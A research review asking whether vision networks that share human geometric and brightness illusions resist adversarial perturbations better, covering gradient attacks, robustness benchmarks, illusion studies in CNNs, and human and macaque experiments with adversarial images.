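# Adversarial Robustness of Vision Models That Reproduce Human Visual Illusions

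## Geometric illusions, adversarial perturbations and the question that links them

People and artificial neural networks both make systematic mistakes about images, but the mistakes look very different. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a person compares two lines of equal length, one with fins that splay outward from its ends and one with fins that fold back over it. The line with the splayed fins looks longer, even after the person has measured both. A neural network can misclassify an image that people recognize easily. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled as a panda and shifted its pixel values by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to people, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

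Some networks misjudge illusion figures much as people do. Researchers have rarely tested directly whether this is related to how easily an attacker can fool a network.

### What a convolutional network computes

Many of the networks in this field are convolutional. The input is an array of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the array. At every position it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results form a new array, called a feature map, and the next layer applies its own filters to that. Each output depends on a neighbourhood of the image, so the surroundings of a line or a grey patch can alter the network's response to it.

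A classifier outputs one score, called a logit, for each category and picks the category with the highest score. An image-restoration network outputs another image. Both learn using a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the correct one. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The same calculation works for the pixels when the weights are fixed, and many attacks use it to change the pixels in ways that increase the loss.

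### Geometric illusions and their strength

*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a geometric illusion as one in which the perceived shape, size, orientation or alignment of an element departs systematically from its physical properties because of what surrounds it. The Müller-Lyer figure makes viewers misjudge length. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two identical discs look different in size because large discs surround one and small discs surround the other. In the Ponzo illusion, two equal bars lying crosswise between converging lines look unequal. In the Zöllner illusion, short diagonal strokes make parallel lines seem to converge or spread apart. In the Poggendorff illusion, a slanting line passes behind a bar, and its two visible parts look misaligned.

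Illusion strength is the physical difference that makes two items look equal. In an adjustment experiment, the observer lengthens or shortens a plain line until it appears to match a line with fins. If the finned line is 100 mm long and the observer sets the plain line to 108 mm, the illusion strength is 8 mm, or 8%. Experimenters can also show many pairs, ask each time which line is longer, and find the plain line's length at which the answers split evenly. For the Zöllner figure, strength is measured as an angle.

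A network trained to name objects doesn't output lengths, so testing whether it misjudges length as people do requires a readout (or decoder), a small model trained to extract length from the network's internal activity. In this report, an illusion-matching network is one whose errors go in the same direction as people's and grow and shrink with theirs as the figure changes.

### One attack, worked through

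An adversarial perturbation is a solution, usually an approximate one, to a maximisation problem. Let $g$ be a classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct category. In the general form that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that achieves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(g(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

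Here $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change, most often as the largest shift in any pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Every pixel value in the altered image must also stay between 0 and 1. A common budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values in an 8-bit image.

Four pixels are enough to show how it works. Let a classifier compute the score $s = w\cdot x$ with weights $w=(1,-2,3,-1)$, and answer A when the score is positive and B when it is negative. The image $x=(0.5,\,0.4,\,0.3,\,0.2)$ belongs to category A. Its score is $0.5-0.8+0.9-0.2=0.4$, so the classifier is right. With the standard logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$, the gradient with respect to the pixels is about $(-0.4,\,0.8,\,-1.2,\,0.4)$. The attacker keeps only the signs and multiplies them by the budget, here 0.1:

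$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)=(-0.1,\,+0.1,\,-0.1,\,+0.1).$$

The attacked image is $(0.4,\,0.5,\,0.2,\,0.3)$ and its score is $0.4-1.0+0.6-0.3=-0.3$. The answer changes to B, and the loss rises from 0.51 to 0.85. No other change within the budget gives a lower score, because every pixel has moved by its full allowance in the direction that reduces the score.

Goodfellow and colleagues named this step the fast gradient sign method. It is exact for a linear classifier like the one above and approximate for a deep network. They also used the linear case to explain why such tiny changes suffice. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and there are $n$ pixel values, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, or $0.1\times1.75\times4=0.7$ in the example. With 100,000 pixel values and the same average weight, an $\epsilon$ of only 0.001 would move the score by 175. The effects of random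 changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

Their experiments on handwritten digits supported this. A linear model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error reached 99% error at a perturbation budget of 0.25. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Later attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD) repeat the gradient step many times. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, PGD returns to the nearest image inside it.

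### Robust accuracy, and how to get it wrong

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when each is attacked within a stated budget. Any measured value is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might succeed where the one used failed. The figure therefore means little unless the budget and the attack are reported with it.

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. A transfer attack uses images computed against one model to fool another, which works because different models often share weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of digits to fool an ordinary network, and a network built to resist attacks misclassified 19.6% of them. When they computed the images against the resistant network instead, the ordinary one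 misclassified 40.9%.

The resistance in that experiment came from adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images that are recomputed as its weights change. This cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely changed the error (86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise). *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes some loss of clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images) as a common trade-off of adversarial training.

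Because weak attacks flatter a model, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual classification loss;
- the same procedure with a loss that does not change when all the logits grow or shrink together;
- FAB, another white-box attack;
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries to the model.

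They ran AutoAttack on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was more than 10% lower. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then made AutoAttack the common test for a public leaderboard of more than 120 models. The leaderboard's top entry for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, is a 2024 network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, so it loses about a fifth of its correct answers under attack.

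AutoAttack can still miss damaging perturbations within the budget, usually because of gradient masking. The model looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to those perturbations. Multiplying all the weights of the four-pixel classifier by 1,000 is enough to cause this. Every decision stays the same, but the score of the original image rises to 400, the computed probability of A rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient rounds to zero. A gradient-sign attack then doesn't change the image, even though the old perturbation still flips the answer. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with nearly this flaw, and dividing its logits by a constant was enough to measure its robustness much more accurately.

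*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists other ways to get the same result, including operations with no usable derivative and randomness that changes the gradient from one run to the next. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), it is a warning sign when a model withstands white-box attacks but falls to black-box ones, because an attacker with less information should do worse.

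A more recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", shows a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. Part of the argument for it was that its gradients looked meaningful to people. For example, an unrestricted attack towards "cat" drew cat-like features. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the defence and measured 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. A plain PGD attack with 500 steps lowered this to 54.0%. Computing the attack on a copy of the model that combined its layers by a simple average, then transferring the images back, gave 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random runs gave 27.5%, and more steps with a different loss gave 11.3%. The test used only 100 images, but a drop of 50 points is far too large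 to be noise. Zhang and colleagues concluded that arguments from the human visual system can help to build intuition for a defence but are not a reliable sign that it works. A claim that an illusion-matching network is robust should likewise be tested with attacks adapted to that network.

### Where the question came from

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks trained for simple image repair respond to illusions as people do. They trained three very small networks, each with one hidden layer of eight feature maps and filters five pixels wide. One removed noise from photographs, one removed blur, and one corrected for the colour of the lighting. None was trained on illusions. The researchers then gave the networks five classical brightness illusions and checked whether the output values shifted in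 the direction that people report. In four of the illusions, identical grey targets look different because of their surroundings. In the fifth, the Chevreul illusion, uniform bands seem to have lighter and darker edges.

| Greyscale figure | Noise removal | Lighting correction | Blur removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon | human-like | opposite | opposite |
| Hong-Shevell | human-like | human-like | human-like |
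| White | human-like, weaker | human-like | human-like |
| Luminance gradient | human-like, weaker | human-like | human-like |
| Chevreul | no effect like the human one | no effect like the human one | human-like |

The match is real but patchy and fragile. Adding pooling layers, which shrink the feature maps, to a deeper noise-removal network reversed its greyscale response to the Dungeon figure. For the original noise-removal network, finer patterns weakened the effect, whereas in people they usually strengthen it. The published version, *Convolutional Neural Networks Can Be Deceived by Visual Illusions* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues), concludes that the networks reproduce the human response to "some" illusion images, a qualifier missing from the preprint. It also adds a control in which two classical image filters each reproduced only one type of illusion, where a target shifts either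 towards the shade of its neighbours or away from it. The small networks for noise and blur reproduced both types.

The group explains illusions as a by-product of repairing natural images efficiently. The results of a follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues, 2019), complicate this explanation. The researchers copied the matching method from human experiments, searching for the colour that, on a neutral background, drew the same response from the network as a patch on a coloured surround. This measures illusion strength in the same units for networks and people. The simpler networks showed illusions, but their matches shifted towards the surrounding colour, whereas human matches shift away from it. The same family of networks had agreed with people in about 80% of cases when the researchers looked only at the direction of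 the output shifts, so whether a network has a human illusion depends a good deal on the test.

Both versions of the original paper end by proposing future work on whether networks that replicate illusions are more resistant to adversarial attacks that do not fool humans. The group's own networks were poorly suited to this test because they output images, so robust accuracy has no direct meaning for them. A test would need either a classifier or another definition of a successful attack.

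A classifier that matches human illusions could have higher, lower or the same robust accuracy as one that does not, given similar size, training data and clean accuracy. Researchers disagree even on whether visual illusions and adversarial errors are related. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) draws a close parallel between them, while *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) holds that they differ in nature.

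Direct work on geometric illusions is also scarce. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) briefly surveys illusions in deep networks and lists brightness effects, the filling-in of surfaces and two face illusions, but no figures like the Müller-Lyer. Much of the evidence below therefore concerns brightness, contour and motion. An error about the shade of a patch may come from a different computation than an error about the length of a line, so applying a result from one to the other requires an extra assumption.

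## Arguments that human-like errors should help, harm or make no difference

An illusion is a bias, the gap between a network's output for a particular figure and the correct value. Vulnerability to attack is a sensitivity, how far the worst possible small change to the input can move the output. The two need not go together. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high can be less affected by a bump to the table than one that is right on average.

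### Bias and sensitivity in a worked example

Let $f(x)$ be a network's estimate of the length of a line in image $x$, and let $\ell(x)$ be the true length. The bias is $f(x)-\ell(x)$. The sensitivity under a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big|\;\approx\;\epsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the general form of this approximation for a network's loss, which extends the reasoning of the four-pixel example to deep networks. Theory guarantees the approximation only for very small changes to the input, but in the paper's experiments average gradient size closely tracked measured vulnerability.

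An invented example shows how the two quantities can differ. Suppose a network estimates length as 0.9 times the shaft plus 0.1 times the distance between the fin tips. On a plain line, the tips are the ends of the shaft, so the estimate is correct. If the shaft is 100 units long and splayed fins put the tips 120 apart, the output is 90 + 12 = 102. If the fins fold back and the tips are 80 apart, the output is 98. This network has a Müller-Lyer illusion of 2% in each direction.

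A second network uses the same formula but also adds a weighted sum of 10,000 background pixels, half with a weight of +0.1 and half with a weight of −0.1. Every test figure has a uniform grey background, so these terms cancel and the outputs are still 102 and 98. An attacker who raises the positively weighted pixels by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01 shifts the estimate by 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10, five times the size of the illusion. Moving each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random would typically shift the estimate by only about 0.1.

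A third network has the added weights but no fin term. It does not reproduce the illusion, and the same attack works on it just as well.

| Invented network | Output, fins splayed | Output, fins folded back | Shift through the added weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin term only | 102 | 98 | 0 |
| Fin term and added weights | 102 | 98 | 10 |
| Added weights only | 100 | 100 | 10 |

A real network would also have to measure the shaft and the fins from pixels, and the example leaves out any weakness in that step. Even so, an experimenter who looked only at the illusion figures could not tell the two networks apart.

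This is the basis of the case for no difference, and the way networks learn adds to it. Training a network to reproduce human length judgements penalises the gap between its output and the human answer on the training figures. Adversarial training penalises something else. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that averaging the loss on a clean image and its attacked version amounts, to first order, to

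$$L(x)+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

The second term directly reduces the gradients. An objective that only rewards matching illusions has no such term, so any gain in robustness would have to be indirect.

Choosing an architecture that produces illusions may not help much either. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, before training, the vulnerability of common feedforward networks grows with the square root of the number of pixel values and hardly depends on how the layers are arranged. Goodfellow and colleagues had used a linear argument to predict growth in direct proportion, but standard starting weights get smaller as the number of inputs rises. Increasing image width from 32 to 224 pixels multiplies the number of inputs by 49 and the predicted vulnerability by 7. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, this dependence on image size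 persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, although a strong enough penalty on the gradients removed it. They suggest that a remedy might require new kinds of network components. Their proof covers only standard ones, so a network with unusual, more brain-like components could be an exception.

### The case for help

Real networks learn all their weights together, so one process could shape both their illusions and their sensitivity. The best-developed candidate is efficient coding, which goes back to the neuroscientist Horace Barlow. According to this idea, a system with limited resources should represent common values more precisely than rare ones. This keeps the average error low but biases individual estimates. A noisy response to an angle is compatible with a wide range of rare angles but only a narrow range of common ones, so the best estimate tends to shift away from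 the common angles.

*Shared visual illusions between humans and artificial neural networks* (Benjamin, Qiu and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to geometric illusions. Acute angles are common in natural scenes, and people consistently see them as wider than they are. In the Zöllner figure, seeing the acute angles between the short strokes and the long lines as wider makes the long lines look tilted. The Hering illusion, in which straight parallel lines seem to bow where they cross a fan of radiating lines, has a similar explanation.

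The researchers looked for the same pattern in two classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, that had learned to name objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They first measured how precisely the early layers represented orientation. If $r(\theta)$ is the list of a layer's responses to a striped pattern at angle $\theta$, then with simple Gaussian noise the precision, or Fisher information, is

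$$J(\theta)=\left\|\frac{\partial r}{\partial\theta}\right\|^2 .$$

AlexNet was most sensitive to changes in orientation near horizontal and vertical, the most common orientations in natural images. A readout trained to extract orientation from AlexNet made the same error that people make. Its estimates shifted away from horizontal and vertical, and the shift grew as the patterns became noisier.

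VGG16 had its highest precision for small angles between two crossed lines. The researchers trained another readout to estimate the local orientation at every pixel, using tens of thousands of drawings of crossing lines with various curvatures. They tested it on the Zöllner and Hering figures, and its errors were in the same direction as people's on both. This is direct evidence about geometric illusions, and neither the network nor the readout had learned from human judgements.

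This evidence is limited, though. The study covers two figures and reports the direction of the errors, but it does not compare their size with the strength of the human illusions. Benjamin and colleagues report no result for the same readout on an untrained network, so some of the bias may have come from the line drawings used to train the readout. They also ran no adversarial attacks.

On a related account, illusions are good guesses. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) credits Weiss and colleagues (2002) with showing that illusions arise in an ideal observer who combines the image with expectations about natural scenes. It adds that networks trained to reconstruct images learn the same expectations implicitly.

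Either account implies robustness only if the network shares the illusion because it relies on the same features as people, and if those features are hard to alter with small pixel changes. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, offer a reason to accept the second condition. People recognize objects largely by shape, and a tiny perturbation cannot change an object's outline much.

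The first step is harder to accept, because a human-like error on the Zöllner figure is weak evidence that a network recognizes objects as people do. Classifiers trained on ImageNet, as VGG16 was, can differ from people in the features they use to name objects. In an experiment that Wichmann and Geirhos review, such classifiers saw pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Depending on the architecture, 57% to 83% of their choices followed the texture, whereas people almost always went by shape.

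A follow-up by some of the same researchers makes the illusion look even less distinctive. In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found heightened sensitivity near horizontal and vertical in VGG16, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, which works largely without convolution. They argue that gradient descent can explain this heightened sensitivity without limited resources, because it learns common features first. In a linear network that reconstructs patches of photographs, sensitivity to a pattern grows at a rate proportional to the pattern's standard deviation across the training images. If training stops early, the network remains less sensitive to the patterns that vary least.

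Architecture also contributes to the pattern. Networks trained on photographs rotated by 45° kept some of their extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical orientations. Overlapping pooling, which AlexNet uses, produces such a preference even without learning. If ordinary training and components are enough to create the pattern, it can't distinguish robust networks from others.

Measuring sensitivity by rotating a striped pattern tests image changes along a single path, while an attacker can choose any combination of pixel changes. Both studies also report relative sensitivity, so doubling all of a layer's responses would double every gradient in that layer but leave the studies' curves the same. Efficient coding theory describes how sensitivity is distributed among features but doesn't limit the total.

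Training time could still link human-like biases to robustness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that continuing to train after the training loss stops falling can improve test accuracy but severely damages robustness. In the linear model of Benjamin and colleagues, longer training also makes sensitivity to common and rare patterns more equal. If attacks exploit the rarer patterns that a network learns late, stopping early might preserve both the human-like biases and some robustness. This conjecture combines results from quite different networks, but researchers could test it by measuring illusion strength and robust accuracy at intervals during one training run.

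### The case for harm

Yang and colleagues attribute geometric illusions to the brain's reliance on relative spatial information instead of absolute geometry. An attacker has another way to fool a network with the same reliance, because changing an object's surroundings changes the network's answer. In the first invented network, someone who could not alter the shaft itself could still increase the length estimate by adding fins. If the network responded to fins too faint for a person to notice, those fins would be an adversarial perturbation.

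The weight on the fins limits how much an attacker can change the estimate. With a weight of 0.1, the attacker has to push the apparent tips 100 units further apart to raise the estimate by 10. A small illusion is therefore of little use to an attacker, at least while the network responds to faint fins in the same way as to clear ones.

Reliance on context can do more harm than this, as a second invented example shows. Suppose a network computes the brightness of a grey patch by subtracting the average value of its surroundings. A patch of 0.5 scores +0.2 on a background of 0.3 and −0.2 on a background of 0.7, which matches the human illusion that a grey patch looks lighter on a dark background. Adding the same amount of light everywhere leaves the score unchanged. But an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can brighten the patch and darken the background, which moves the score by $2\epsilon$.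 If the network used only the patch, the score would move by only $\epsilon$. The subtraction that causes the illusion and protects against changes in lighting also doubles the worst-case sensitivity, so making a network more robust to everyday distortions can make it less robust to attack.

Some evidence suggests that existing networks depend too much on context. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, an essay by the computer vision researcher Ali Borji, lists missing objects in unfamiliar settings, such as an elephant in a living room, among the networks' known failures. But an unfamiliar setting is a large, visible change, so this failure doesn't show whether the same dependence makes small perturbations more damaging.

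The faint-fin attack also raises a problem of definition. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out that an adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, even if the change is visible and people make the same mistake. By that definition, faint fins that mislead both a person and a network about a line's length are still a successful attack. If human judgement were the standard, however, the network's answer would be correct. Researchers who study attacks on length estimates therefore have to specify whether the correct answer is the measured length or the length people perceive, because a network that reproduces the illusion could look weak when judged against measured length and strong when judged against human perception.

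### Does a difference in kind rule out a common cause?

Some researchers reject the comparison between illusions and adversarial examples altogether. Wichmann and Geirhos base their argument on the formal definition of an adversarial perturbation, which includes targeted attacks, where the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. For example, they made a standard ResNet-50 classifier label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile by changing each pixel by at most 0.01.

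Wichmann and Geirhos's "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of that size could make a person see the bananas as a crocodile. They concede that this is strictly unknown, because human responses vary from trial to trial and people don't supply gradients for an attacker to follow. They say they would be proved wrong if people choosing between "banana" and "crocodile" picked the crocodile after looking directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations made for networks can sway people who see an image briefly, but Wichmann and Geirhos regard that as a different and much easier test, which used larger perturbations and pairs of related categories such as cat and dog.

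They state categorically that "none of the visual illusions we know are adversarial examples." An illusion depends on a very particular arrangement of shapes or viewing angle, whereas an attacker can start from almost any photograph. The pixel changes also differ in size. Reversing the black fins of a Müller-Lyer figure on a white page changes some pixels by the full range of 1, a hundred times the change allowed in the banana example.

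Borji makes a similar case with four remarks:

- human vision is far more robust than current networks, especially at recognizing objects;
- inventing an illusion takes skill and effort, while one step along the gradient often produces an adversarial image;
- illusions affect a tiny part of what people see and cost them little, while adversarial examples are everywhere and can cause serious mistakes;
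- different illusions exploit different functions of the brain, such as motion processing or attention, and networks that become more complicated may acquire more weaknesses of their own.

Wichmann and Geirhos are right as a matter of definition, and people who cite the Müller-Lyer illusion as evidence that humans also have adversarial examples are mistaken. Some of the supporting points are weaker. The contrast in effort partly reflects the available tools, since nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels. Illusion figures are rare, but the bias behind them may be common. If people overestimate acute angles in general, as Benjamin and colleagues describe, the Zöllner figure exposes an error that is usually too small or unimportant to notice.

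None of this shows whether the two kinds of error share a cause. In the brightness example, the illusion figures are not adversarial examples, because their backgrounds differ by 0.4. But one subtraction produces both the illusion and half of the worst-case sensitivity, so removing it would reduce both. In the second length network, the illusion and the main weakness come from separate terms, so removing either would leave the other unchanged. The definitions are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which case a real network resembles.

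Borji says in a footnote that the visual system measures relative differences and contrast instead of exact intensities, and that illusions are a minor drawback compared with the resulting robustness to a wide range of distortions. If illusions and robustness do share this cause, a network that also measured relative differences and contrast might gain the same robustness. The brightness example shows why that could fail for adversarial attacks even if it holds for changes in lighting.

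Wiyatno and colleagues go further and propose that illusions and adversarial errors share a single mechanism. Perception relies on assumptions that usually improve accuracy, and both illusions and adversarial perturbations push the input away from the natural images for which those assumptions hold. They mention the theory that the Müller-Lyer illusion reflects an expectation of box-like corners in people who live among rectangular buildings. The proposal is too broad to predict much. A line drawing is visibly unlike a natural scene, while an attacked photograph differs only slightly from one, and many other unnatural inputs cause neither kind of error. To be useful, the proposal would have to identify the computation that fails in both cases. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) identifies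 the failing computation for a motion illusion in a model of the fly's visual system.

The corresponding experiment for geometric illusions would be to find the part of a classifier that produces the length or angle error, weaken it without changing clean accuracy, and attack the network before and after. A rise in robust accuracy would support the argument that human-like errors harm robustness, and a fall would support the argument that they help. If the illusion shrank but robust accuracy did not change, the illusion and the adversarial errors would have separate causes in that network, as they do in the second length network.

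## Experiments on people and monkeys shown adversarial images

A weak attack can make people look more robust than they are, just as it can with a network. Researchers can't get gradients from human vision, so they have to build adversarial images against a network and hope that the images also fool people. Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, computed a perturbation against GoogLeNet that made it classify a panda as a gibbon, but people still saw a panda. The hope that human-like errors bring robustness is based on such results, because people resisted the perturbation even though they have illusions.

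### Brief glimpses of perturbed photographs

To make their attack transfer, Elsayed and colleagues computed each perturbation against ten convolutional networks at once, because an image that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a layer in front of each network that imitated the eye's loss of sharpness away from the centre of gaze, so that the attack could not depend on detail that people would miss. The attack could change each pixel by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the common limit of 8/255. People can see a perturbation of that size but, given time, generally still recognize the object.

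Thirty-eight people saw photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns, and then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers flipped some perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept their size and texture but broke their alignment with the object. On two networks outside the original ten, the aligned perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers.

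People made more mistakes with the aligned perturbations too, though the effect was much smaller. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) presents the same data and reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control.

Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether perturbations cause mistakes only by degrading the image. They showed people objects that belonged to neither category, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. Both answers were wrong, but people chose the targeted one more than half the time in all three pairs of categories. The perturbations therefore carried some information about the target that people could use.

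The short exposure helped reveal the effect. When Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit from the cat and dog task, people made errors on 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls. They acknowledge that the aligned perturbations may cause some of the difference by hiding useful parts of the object.

### Subtle perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran experiments with smaller budgets, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps, and no time limit. Each participant saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named category. Between 389 and 396 people took part in each of three experiments, which differed in what the two versions were:

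- a photograph of a cat, say, perturbed to look more cat-like to the networks in one version and less cat-like in the other;
- a photograph of something else perturbed towards "cat", next to the same photograph with the mirror image of that perturbation;
- a photograph perturbed towards "cat", next to the same photograph perturbed towards "truck".

The third design is the most convincing because each participant chose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture therefore cannot explain a shift towards the correct target. People still tended to choose the picture that the networks predicted, and this tendency grew with the perturbation budget.

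At a perturbation budget of 2, people in the third experiment chose the adversarial option on about 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%. If the perturbation determined some answers and the rest were guesses, it determined about 4% of people's answers and about 71% of the network's.

A shift of two points can be statistically reliable because the experiment collected so many answers. Each of the 389 participants completed 96 test trials. If the trials were split equally among the four budgets, there were about 9,300 answers at the smallest one, and chance alone would seldom move the average by more than a point. But a reliable shift doesn't show whether anyone mistook one object for another.

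Suppose a photograph of an omelette gives a person 10 units of evidence for "omelette" and 1 for "cat", and a perturbation raises the evidence for "cat" to 1.1. The person now has a slight reason to pick the perturbed photograph when asked which of two omelettes is more cat-like, but would still classify it as an omelette because the evidence for "cat" has not overtaken the evidence for "omelette". In a separate test, Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single attacked images, and the participants made few errors even at a budget of 16.

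When people chose between images perturbed using convolutional networks and images perturbed using vision transformers, they more often picked the transformer's version as closer to the target category. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the difference in edges (rank correlation 0.16), which fits the idea that people use shape. Geometric illusions also depend on lines and edges, but participants in these experiments did not judge lengths or angles.

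### Guessing the machine's label

Another way to look for shared weaknesses is to test whether people can guess how a network labels an image that fools it. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments, in most of which participants guessed a machine's answer. Many of the images were abstract patterns, rather than perturbed photographs, that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel".

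When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. With 48 labels on the screen, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. Results were similar for altered digits, photographs with a small patch of visible noise, and three-dimensional objects with misleading textures. However, Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could find the gibbon in the panda picture. They also noted that an image can look like something without appearing to be that thing, as a cloud can look like a dog.

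Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these results and found much weaker agreement than the headline figures suggest. In the task with 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on 2 of 48 images counted as agreeing with it. By that measure, about 45% of blindfolded participants would also count as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, against a chance level of 2%, and no one matched it on as many as half. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance.

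Their five new experiments suggest that people were making educated guesses from colour and simple shapes:

1. With four labels to choose from, agreement was 49.8% when the three alternatives were random. It fell to 28.5%, close to the chance level of 25%, when the alternatives shared visible features with the image. A glowing orange curve labelled "volcano", for instance, could equally suggest a table lamp.
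2. For the same categories, a different choice of fooling images moved agreement from well above chance to below it, although the network was just as confident about both sets.
3. With ten labels, people matched networks trained on photographs about 26% of the time, but were near chance for images that fooled networks trained on handwritten digits.
4. Newly generated images resembling television static produced only chance agreement, and not one image did better.
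5. Images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed still fared no better than chance with people once the alternative labels were plausible.

The last result weakens the argument that transfer between networks is evidence of features that people share, because networks can agree with each other for reasons that have little to do with human vision. But most of these images were abstract patterns, so the dispute is more relevant to whether networks and people share features than to whether a small change to an image can mislead a person.

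### Attacks on neurons in monkey visual cortex

Neurons might be sensitive to image changes that don't affect a person's answers. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) used adversarial images to attack a macaque's inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain pathway that supports object recognition. They recorded from 21 sites, each of which could pick up several neighbouring neurons, and compared IT with the layer just before a network's category scores.

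Their budgets limit the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. If $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to image $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is how much that response normally varies across unaltered images, the site's sensitivity is

$$\tilde s_i(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\right].$$

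Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes it possible to compare spikes per second in a brain with the arbitrary units of a network.

The researchers had no gradients for the monkey's neurons, so they built a substitute by adding a readout to an adversarially trained network to predict the 21 sites' responses. They used PGD to find perturbations that should raise or lower each predicted response. They then showed the monkey the clean and attacked images for 100 milliseconds each and retrained the model on the recordings. They repeated this over six days. At the smallest perturbation budget, 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

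Individual units in a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's. The comparison even favoured the monkey, because the researchers attacked the networks with their true gradients and the brain with an imperfect model, and a better model could only raise the brain's measured sensitivity.

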